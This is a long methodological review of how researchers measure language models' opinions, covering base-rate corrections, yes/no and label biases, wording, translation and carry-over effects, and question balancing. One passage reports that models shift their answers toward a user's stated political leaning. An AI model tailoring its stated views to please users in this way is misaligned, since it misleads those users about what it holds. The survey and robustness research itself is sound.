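In one of their examples, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The neutral prompt is "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher raw probability, but "it was 3 AM" had the higher corrected score.

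For an opinion, the prompt might be "Should cars stay out of the city centre? Answer:" and the neutral prompt just "Answer:". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| After the neutral prompt | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the ratio (PMI_DC) | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The raw score favours "yes" by two to one, while the corrected score favours "no". Both corrected scores are positive because a real question makes either reply more likely than a bare "Answer:" does, so only the difference between them shows which way the question shifts the model. Subtracting the log-odds after the neutral prompt (+1.39) from the log-odds after the question (+0.69) gives the same result in one step, −0.69. The model would still write "Yes" twice as often as "No", but the question has made "No" relatively more likely than it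 was after the neutral prompt.

The subtraction can also deal with competing wordings. The probability of a wording is the probability of its meaning times the share of that meaning which the wording receives. If "Whirlpool bath" gets 2 per cent of all replies that mean a bath, both after the question and after the neutral prompt, the 2 per cent cancels:

P(wording | question) / P(wording | neutral prompt) = P(meaning | question) / P(meaning | neutral prompt)

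The division removes the effect of the phrase's rarity, but it cannot do so without also removing the base rate of the meaning.

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with others on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. It was best or tied for best on 63 to 87 per cent of the sets, depending on the model's size. On a test of elementary science, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33 to 58 per cent.

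They also tested whether competing wordings explained the gain. They reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence, such as "the bar closed", after each option, which left no wordings to compete. Before the reversal, "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability of −20 and "it was 3 AM" −16, although they mean nearly the same. Afterwards, both scores were about −12. But across the whole set, the reversal raised the raw score of any of the four GPT-3 models by at most one percentage point, and it lowered the largest model's score from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. That model's corrected score on the original questions was 89.2 per cent. The reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden part of the effect, but the experiment supports the explanation only weakly.

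The correction did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which is the format closest to an opinion question. It lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model from 58.5 to 53.5 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues think the questions were too hard for these models. If a model's probabilities contain no information about the right answer, removing the base rate leaves mostly noise, and this is harder to detect with opinion questions because they have no answer key.

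Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) later used the correction in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, which asked models whether arguments were logically valid. With raw scores, several models called every argument valid. The main finding, that models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions, held with and without the correction. But on a different logic puzzle, some models were more accurate with raw scores. Whether to correct is therefore another choice of scoring rule, like those Tsvilodub and colleagues compared, and a study should report both raw and corrected scores.

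### Empty questions and option labels

Zhao and colleagues developed a similar correction for prompts that contain solved examples. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that appeared often or last in the examples. To measure this tendency, they replaced the new item with an input with no content, such as "N/A". One prompt was for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and included one example of each. When the input was "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent instead of the expected 50.

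Content-free calibration divides each answer's probability by its probability after the empty input and rescales the results to sum to 1. A review with 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative" gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, which rescale to 0.48 and 0.52. The arithmetic is the same as for PMI_DC, but the neutral prompt keeps the instructions and examples, so their influence counts as part of the base rate. Calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

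Option labels have base rates as well. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave Llama-30B 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. It chose A for 34.6 per cent of them and D for 15.8 per cent. Their method, PriDe, estimates this preference, which they call a prior, without an empty input. It assumes that the probability of a label breaks down into two parts:

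log P(label) = log prior(label) + log P(option text) + constant

The researcher rearranges the option texts until each has appeared once next to each label, then averages each label's log-probabilities. The texts therefore contribute equally to all the averages, and the remaining differences between labels are the prior.

Suppose there are two options, and A has a probability of 0.70 when it stands for "agree" and 0.60 when it stands for "disagree". B then has 0.30 and 0.40. Averaging the logarithms for each letter and rescaling gives a prior of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Dividing by the prior and rescaling again gives "agree" a probability of 0.55 in both orders, whereas in the raw scores the option labelled A was always more likely.

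To save computation, PriDe estimates the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5 per cent, and applies the average to the rest. In tests with 20 models, a prior from one subject area also reduced the bias in others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The prior also includes any preference for the first or last position, because A always came first. But the method assumes that moving an option does not change the model's preference for its text, and it cannot correct for the base rates of words such as "yes" and "agree".

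### A version without token probabilities

For models that return no token probabilities, Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, ask the model to write the probabilities down. Their method builds on contrastive estimation, in which a model has to pick out a real answer from a list of decoys. If the decoys are random draws according to the base rates, the chance that a given answer is the real one is proportional to

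P(answer | question) / P(answer)

A common answer could easily be on the list as a decoy, so its presence is weaker evidence that it is the real answer. With the ratios of 1.5 and 3 from the car example, an ideal judge would give "yes" a one-third chance of being the real answer and "no" a two-thirds chance.

These figures depend on which answers are listed, so researchers cannot compare them between lists. Woodrow and Piech add a category called OTHER for everything the list leaves out. The model then no longer has to divide all the probability among the listed answers, and its figure for each answer estimates P(answer | question). They prompt the model separately for the answer's base rate, using a few examples of the task, and subtract the logarithm of the base rate from the logarithm of the first estimate to get the PMI.

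They tested the method on three collections of human responses, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. The rank correlation between the estimated and the true PMI was 0.70 for word associations, 0.57 for emotions expressed in Reddit comments and 0.78 for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Using the true base rates instead of the model's estimates raised the correlation to 0.88 for word associations and 0.65 for emotions, so much of the error came from the estimated base rates. Repeating the prompts would probably not help much. When Woodrow and Piech ran a simpler prompt ten times on 50 word pairs, the runs agreed closely with each other (0.86) but much less with the human data (0.43).

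PromptNCE has not yet been tested on opinions. It estimates how people respond, so on a survey question it would predict the respondents' answers. A researcher could ask the model about its own answers instead, but the percentages models write often don't match the answers they give. Woodrow and Piech also warn that OTHER may absorb the probability of near-synonyms, which would bring back the problem of competing wordings.

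### Does a neutral prompt measure the right bias?

Subtracting a base rate works only if the bias is the same under the neutral prompt as under the real question. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested this with 16 open models and simple questions that have known answers. Some questions, from the COMPS dataset, were about general knowledge ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?"). Others, from EWoK, were about a short context, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao is making Yan's job easier. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so a model that says "yes" more often than "no" has a bias.

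They compared two corrections. One subtracts the log-probabilities that "yes" and "no" have at the start of a text. The other calculates the average log-odds of "yes" against "no" over a sample of the test questions and subtracts it from the log-odds of the remaining questions. This table shows how much each correction changed the average bias. A value of −100 per cent means the correction removed the bias completely, and a value below −100 per cent means it created a bias in the opposite direction.

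| Questions | Prompt | No-context base rate | Average over similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS | Question only | −151% | −102% |
| COMPS | With two examples | −56% | −93% |
| EWoK | Question only | −136% | −91% |
| EWoK | With two examples | −208% | −106% |

In the last row, the no-context correction replaced the original bias with an opposite bias of about the same size. That correction used the unconditional base rate, and a neutral prompt that resembles the question might work better.

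Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared content-free calibration, which uses such a prompt, with other methods. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this calibration removed between 30 and 92 per cent of the bias on four sets of yes-or-no questions, but it made the bias much worse on questions with four lettered options. On the social science questions, for example, the distance between the model's choices and an even spread over the letters rose from 0.04 to 0.39, and accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. The instruction-tuned version lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on each of the four-option sets. The same kind of neutral prompt can therefore correct too little for one format and far too much for another, and a researcher who has only opinion questions cannot tell which has happened.

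The bias also depends on the questions. In the 2025 study, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the COMPS questions when the prompt contained nothing else, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the EWoK questions. In 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction estimated in one setting worked in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22 per cent of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10 per cent of those between models or between prompt formats. It is therefore risky to apply a correction estimated on factual questions to opinions.

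Averaging over the opinion questions themselves measures the bias correctly only if an unbiased model would lean towards "yes" and "no" equally across the set. Suppose a model's log-odds for "yes" on three policies are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Subtracting the average gives −0.5, 0 and +0.5. If the model really favours all three policies, it now appears to oppose one. The corrected scores still rank the policies in the right order, but they no longer show whether the model supports any of them. Asking every question in both polarities would balance the set without needing questions whose answers are known.

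The result also depends on the neutral prompt. If the neutral prompt in the example about cars had given "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04, the corrected scores would have been 0.69 and 0.41, favouring "yes". Zhao and colleagues tried eight empty inputs, including "N/A", "abc" and random letters. On a test of film reviews, all eight improved GPT-3's accuracy, from 66.5 per cent to between 69.1 and 79.4. The best input for the reviews, "the man.", was among the weaker ones for sorting news articles. Averaging three of the inputs came within half a percentage point of the best result on the reviews and gave the best result on the news. Researchers measuring opinions can use several neutral prompts and report how much the corrected scores differ. If the preferred answer changes with the neutral prompt, the corrected scores do not establish which answer the model favours.

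The correction may also penalize stock replies too heavily. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, used a single question mark as the neutral prompt. He took the idea from survey methods that reward people for answers that turn out to be more common than expected. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-2 7B from 34 to 58 per cent, but in the category on misinformation, accuracy fell from 75 to 8 per cent. Goel observes that in many of the categories that got worse, including this one, the correct reply was "I have no comment." That reply fits almost any question, so it probably has a high base rate and loses more from the subtraction than other answers do. Goel left opinions out of his study, but the same would apply to "It depends" or a polite refusal in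 an opinion survey, and the correction could make a model look more opinionated than it is.

### Whether to remove a leaning towards "agree"

A researcher might want to include a model's general tendency to answer "agree" in the measurement. If a chat model tends to go along with whatever people propose, it will do so in real conversations too. Subtracting the base rate removes this tendency along with the effect of the word's frequency, since both make "agree" more likely after a neutral prompt.

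A general leaning towards one answer is not a position on any issue. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether cars should stay out of the city centre, and "yes" again when asked whether they should be allowed in. We can infer that it tends to say "yes", but not what its stance on cars is. This tendency is a real property of the model and worth reporting as a separate figure.

A bias towards one answer may not reflect a tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found a bias towards answering "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". In the 2025 study by Bhatt and Ivanova, adding two solved examples to the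 prompt switched the MPT models from a slight leaning towards "yes" to one towards "no" on the same questions, which would be unlikely if they had a stable tendency to agree.

A neutral prompt cannot show where a leaning comes from. As *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out, a single "yes" combines a verdict, a word and often a position in the list of options, and researchers have to vary these separately to tell them apart. In its tests of ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the response. The raw score is still the right one for predicting the replies users will get to a question asked in one particular form, because the leaning affects those replies too.

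## How wording, order and answer format change the result

Subtracting a base rate can at best remove a model's leaning towards a particular word or label. The answer can also change with the order of the options, the name used for a policy, or the questions that came before. Some of these changes should have no effect, while others should reverse the answer, so a count of changed answers is hard to interpret without knowing what the researcher changed.

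### Which changes should leave an answer alone

Some changes to a question keep its meaning. A researcher can replace the labels A and B with 1 and 2, list the options in the opposite order, or rewrite "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" as "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The model should choose the same option each time, even if that option now has a different label.

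Other wording changes reverse a question's meaning. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* says that in a coherent set of answers, "yes" to "do you approve?" should mirror "no" to "do you oppose?". The log-odds of "yes" against "no" should then change sign but not size, for example from +1.2 to −1.2. A model that goes from +1.2 to +0.4 has answered "yes" to both questions.

A researcher can also add content to a question, for instance by using a loaded term or opening with a premise. A question that first mentions pressure on public services gives a reason to restrict immigration. A sensible respondent may take that reason into account, so a different answer is not necessarily a fault.

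It is not always clear whether two questions are paraphrases. Someone could consistently answer "yes" to "Should the government provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants?" and "no" to "Is it the government's responsibility to offer a route to citizenship?", because people can favour a policy without thinking that the government has a duty to adopt it. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics by hand and removed three for subtle differences of this kind. Reversals have a similar problem, because someone with no view on a policy can truthfully answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it.

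Politically contested names are the hardest cases. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are names for the same American tax, so a respondent with a settled view on abolishing it should give the same answer under either name. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" refer to roughly the same people, but the first term stresses missing papers and the second a breach of the law. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs in *Framing the Narrative* and acknowledge that the terms are not always strict synonyms.

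When two versions of a question get different answers, we can check whether both propose the same policy. If the policy is the same under either name, the gap between the answers can't be part of the model's stance on it, so we can count the gap as a question effect. That effect is worth reporting separately because it shows how the model responds to partisan language. If the versions describe different policies or give different reasons, the model may have answered two different questions.

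### Labels, option order and answer scales

One of the studies that opened this line of research found that labels could matter more than content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as sex, health insurance and income. They read the probabilities of the option letters, averaged them over the possible orders of the options, and calculated

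A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. A model that responds only to the content has an A-bias of zero, because every option appears next to the letter A equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. It also persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions in the list, so it was not merely a preference for the first option.

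Averaged over all orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including those on which nearly all Americans give the same answer. A model that always picks A would also produce an even split, because each option is labeled A equally often, so this result does not mean that the models had balanced views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, when models are compared with the public, they therefore appear to best represent whichever group's answers are closest to an even split.

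Labels can also change answers to moral questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models cannot be upheld.

Researchers can also vary the wording, number and direction of the points on an answer scale. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, took 1,235 questions from OpinionQA, wrote five variants of each answer scale and put the options in six orders. They tested eight open-weight models in base and instruction-tuned versions, with four label formats. The base models were severely unstable and sometimes moved to the opposite end of the scale on the same question. Instruction tuning roughly halved the variance of the answers. When the options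 were in random order, the instruction-tuned models were more consistent without labels, which Kandlinger and colleagues attribute to conflicts between a label and the option it stands for.

### Reversed questions and the pull of "yes" and "no"

People tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested language models for this and four other effects known from surveys of people. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions and sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. To test acquiescence, they changed a choice between "more united" and "more divided" to "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" As a control, they added typing errors, which barely affect people's answers.

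No model matched the human pattern on all five effects, and typing errors significantly changed the answers of every model. Changes in wording affected the answers of the Llama 2 chat versions less than those of the base versions, but typing errors affected them more. However, some of the question pairs did not simply reverse the wording. One pair meant to test "allow" against "forbid" contrasts voting as a privilege the state can limit with voting as a fundamental right, which adds an argument to each side.

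Braun objected to the phrase "wouldn't you agree" because a reply of "yes" can be ambiguous. His larger study covers 37,975 question variations, five models and nine tasks. The models classify passages from legal documents, for example by deciding whether a contract clause is valid, so the tasks do not ask for opinions. Each question appeared in five versions. A model might have to choose between "Valid" and "Void", say whether the clause is valid, or say whether it agrees or disagrees that the clause is valid. The fifth version used "don't you agree".

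In English, the models rejected the first of two options more often when they were asked a yes-or-no question about it than when they had to choose between the two. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of the 3,394 questions, but answered "no" to 2,145 of the 3,394 when asked only about the first. Across the five models, these rejections rose by 31 to 203 per cent. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. A tendency to pick whichever option is listed first might explain part of the rise, since the two-option version always began with the option that later became "yes".

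Braun concludes on weak evidence that the models favour "no" even when it expresses agreement. He counts how much more often a model answers "no" to "do you disagree?" than it chose the second option in the two-option version. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option, which most models chose more often, so even perfectly consistent answers could produce a large rise. Comparing "do you agree?" with "do you disagree?" is more informative because a consistent model answers "no" to exactly one question in each pair, for a total of 3,394 "no" answers in English.

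| Model | "No" to "do you agree?" | "No" to "do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Four of the totals are well below 3,394, so those models said "yes" too often on this flip pair. GPT-4o's total is nearly balanced, although its individual answers may still contradict each other. Braun's counts show that phrasing has large effects, but they don't show that the models share a bias towards "no".

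The evidence for such a leaning is better in moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in several experiments in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Models tend to say "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

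Both versions are necessary because models also favour inaction. In the first experiment, which the preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* also describes, models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas, and the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. That preference could explain a "no" to the first question about the meeting, but not a "no" to the second, which recommends acting.

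In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 participants, most of the models leaned towards "no" and gave different advice depending on the wording, while people did not. A fourth experiment traced the bias to fine-tuning by comparing models with and without it. Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and later models may not lean the same way. The direction also varies, since Bhatt and Ivanova found models leaning both ways on factual questions.

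### Loaded terms and premises

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In a separate test, the two versions had opposing premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text. Three of the ten (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) then rated the free-text answers on the same scale.

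Answers moved towards the side the wording suggested. On average, answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 points for premises. Changing only the contested terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

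Some reversals could be due to chance, because the researchers sampled the answers. When they repeated a multiple-choice question with the same terms, each model contradicted itself in at most 10.9 per cent of cases, but changing the terms reversed 24.0 per cent of the open-weight models' multiple-choice pairs. In free text, the reversal rate was 9.8 per cent and depended on which model rated the replies.

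The effect of the premises is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated separate statements from the two sides, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. A model that chose "agree" for both statements would get a 4 for the first and a 2 for the second without changing its position, so a general tendency to agree would look like an effect of the premises. That tendency can't explain the free-text results, where the premises had an even larger effect in most models. However, a free-text reply that discusses a premise may seem closer to that premise's side than it is.

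Telling the model about the user also adds content to the prompt. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards the user's side. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

### The same questionnaire in three languages

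Translation changes every word of a test item but should keep its meaning. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. The test scores respondents on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to 10.

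All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, the one that was further left, or more libertarian, in English was no longer so in Spanish or French. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis. The largest shift was in GPT-3.5's economic score, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French. Newer models moved less and often in the other direction.

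The official translations could have caused these shifts, so the researchers repeated the test with machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that did not depend on a few statements, 12 remained. The researchers also reworded the statements within each language by translating them into German and back. In English, this moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift between English and Spanish disappeared with the reworded statements. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

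Levy Yeyati and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, which found very few differences in models' answers across five Western European languages. That study used 239 statements from voting advice tools and included only the six of fifteen models that passed its robustness tests. This selection may have removed the models most likely to change their answers.

### How an earlier answer changes the next one

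Levy Yeyati and colleagues submitted each statement separately, so no answer could influence another. When a model answers several questions in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in the prompt. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how those answers affect later ones in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong asked six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Asking the questions in ordered pairs gives 30 pairs for each subject and 3,600 in total.

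Armstrong did not let the model answer the first question, q1, but inserted either "Yes" or "No" as its answer. The model then received the second question, q2. The coupling between the two is

coupling(q1, q2) = log-odds(q2 | "Yes" to q1) − log-odds(q2 | "No" to q1)

where the log-odds compare "yes" with "no". If the log-odds for the second answer are +1.4 after "Yes" and +0.9 after "No", the coupling is +0.5, and the first answer has pulled the second in the same direction. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause the whole difference.

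In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of between 0.06 and 0.22, depending on the model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the change was 0.71. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely (a positive coupling) in only 19 per cent of pairs, and usually made it less likely. Some negative coupling is reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in one Qwen3 model, replacing a system prompt about an opinion survey with one about a helpful assistant raised the share of positive couplings from 12 to 81 per cent. The questions were the same, so the logical relations between them cannot explain the change.

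Most of the effect passes through one direction in the model's internal activity. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Armstrong subtracted the point for an inserted "No" from the point for "Yes" and averaged these differences over many questions to get a shared direction. To test its role, Armstrong held the model's activity along this direction at a constant average value in a range of layers. This left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75 per cent in the instruction-tuned models.

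Removing the shared direction in two Qwen3 models also reversed 34 to 40 per cent of the answers to questions asked alone. Armstrong infers that the direction carries part of the general disposition to answer "yes" or "no", as well as the previous answer. Answers that a model generates itself may have a different effect from inserted ones, and all the questions were binary. For a survey, the simplest precaution against carry-over from earlier answers is to start a new session for each question.

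### Studies that found stable answers

Moore, Deshpande and Yang reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. They used GPT-4 to write 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. They then compared the probabilities of the option letters across versions with a form of the Jensen-Shannon measure, which is zero when all the distributions match and about 0.46 for a model that switches completely between "support" and "oppose". For related questions, the average was 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 70B and 0.29 for 84 human participants.

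Part of this gap comes from the measure, because the researchers recorded each person's answer as all or nothing. A person who changes sides moves from 1 to 0, while a model can move from 0.6 to 0.4. A model that gave "support" a probability of 0.6 in half the versions and "oppose" 0.6 in the other half would score only about 0.07. This may also be why Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than most chat models, whereas Kandlinger and colleagues found the opposite. Base models spread their probabilities more evenly, so a change in their preferred answer is smaller on this measure.

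"Yes" also usually means the same thing in every paraphrase of a question, so a model that always answers "yes" will seem perfectly consistent across them. Only a reversed question, where "yes" means the opposite, would reveal the problem. Moore and colleagues found chat models more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. But "yes" meant support in 94 per cent of the uncontroversial English questions about the United States and in only 65 per cent of the controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore also have seemed more consistent on the uncontroversial topics when the researchers compared answers to related questions.

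*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with real politicians, judges and voters, using the models' votes on 1,221 bills from the US Congress and their answers to questions from court cases and a voter survey. The models' political placements stayed broadly the same when the researchers reworded the prompt or stopped asking the model to play a role such as a member of Congress. Answers were also largely consistent when the researchers shuffled the options, except in the smallest model.

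This is consistent with wording having large effects on single questions. If a change of wording pushes some answers to the left and others to the right at random, its effect on an average over n questions shrinks by a factor of √n, which is about 35 for 1,221 votes. A general tendency to answer "yes" cancels out only if "yes" means a left-wing vote as often as a right-wing one. Aldahoul and colleagues themselves write that a model's positions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. They also found that many models combine strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others, which an overall placement hides.

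Studies disagree for several reasons. Large instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to labels than the small and older models in the early studies, and paraphrasing a question usually affects the answers less than changing the options does. Researchers also summarise the answers differently. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any rewording changed the model's side, which is a stricter standard than a small average distance between distributions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between answers to original and reworded English statements, even though the economic scores of four models moved by up to 2.5 points. A correlation can stay high when many answers shift in the same direction.

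### Are opinions less stable than factual answers?

Comparing opinions with factual answers helps show whether instability reflects how models handle prompts in general. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual multiple-choice questions with three sets of questions about values and politics, using models from four families. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions to which a model gave its most common answer, so a model that gives the same answer to eight of ten versions scores 0.80. Consistency averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions.

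| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout of the prompt | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order may be unreliable. A model that answers 80 per cent of factual questions correctly in every order must have a consistency of at least 0.80, so 0.485 would mean that changing the order disrupted even simple knowledge questions. Alternatively, the calculation may have compared letters instead of the options they stood for. The method section describes converting replaced labels back to the original options, but it describes no such step for shuffled options. Without option order, the average consistency is 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions,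 so most of the gap remains.

The gap could arise even if opinions are not inherently less stable. The options in a factual question are distinct, while those in an opinion question are often neighboring points on a scale. This measure counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a full change of answer, although the model has stayed on the same side. Models may also have stronger leanings on factual questions. On either kind of question, a small shift in log-odds can reverse an answer that starts at 0.2 but not one that starts at 4, so a fair test would compare factual and opinion questions with similar starting log-odds. Kamal and colleagues recorded only the chosen answers, so they could not make this comparison.

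Framing also affects factual answers. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics. For the yes-or-no questions, they wrote at least 54 versions of each case, which named either the right answer or a wrong one, in plain or negated form, with or without a premise. Average accuracy was high, but the models almost never got every version of a case right. This standard is very strict, because a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each version correctly would get all 54 right only 6 per cent of the time.

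## Rewriting and balancing questions

Every question form has some effect on the answer, so researchers measure a stance by asking the same question in several forms, arranged so that the effects partly cancel out. This rewriting, testing and balancing is called question refinement, and most of it comes from survey design.

### One question, step by step

The researcher first decides what the question should measure. The World Values Survey has an item about having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave it to eleven models, along with 88 other political statements, in *Only a Little to the Left*. The item combines two issues, since someone might accept a leader who overrides parliament but not one who abolishes elections. To measure only the attitude to elections, we could ask: "Should a head of government be able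 to stay in office without facing elections?"

The topic also has to make sense for a language model. Libovický left out survey questions about income, health and personal experiences because models would probably refuse to answer them.

The next step is to write several wordings, such as "Should heads of government be allowed to remain in office without elections?" The request around the question should vary too. When Röttger and colleagues asked a Mistral model how it "perceives" the Political Compass propositions instead of for its "perspective", the model's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0. Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024) point out in *Yes, no, maybe?* that most earlier studies tested stability on a small scale. They paraphrased Political Compass statements and found that a statement's length and its positive or negative tone affected the answers. Paraphrases that are all longer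 or more positive than the original will therefore not balance each other out.

Someone then has to check that the forms mean the same. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement, and one of them read all 178 results and found that only two had failed. The approved opposite of the strong-leader item was that it is "crucial" to have a "democratic leader" who works well with parliament and answers to the people through elections. A respondent could disagree with both statements by rejecting the strong leader while doubting that good relations with parliament are crucial. For our narrower question, a closer opposite is "Should a head of government have to face elections to stay in office?" Anyone with a settled view should answer "yes" to exactly one of the two questions.

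In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to write such opposites for 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The writers changed as few words as possible, trying the main verb first and then, if that didn't work, the key adjective. They also wrote a version with an explicit "not".

The researcher also removes loaded terms and hidden premises. In the original item, "strong" is a compliment, and "bother with" presents parliament and elections as a nuisance. An opening such as "In these unstable times" would supply a reason to agree. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues distinguish synonyms, antonyms and phrases that seek agreement in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. The researcher can average answers to synonym wordings directly and answers to antonym wordings after reversing the sign, but must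 remove phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". But people answered the original item, so rewriting it makes the model's answers harder to compare with theirs. If the comparison matters, the researcher can also ask the original and report those answers separately.

Balancing means every answer appears equally often in each position and with each polarity. This table shows invented results for our question. The last column reverses the sign for the opposite question, so a negative number always means a preference for elections.

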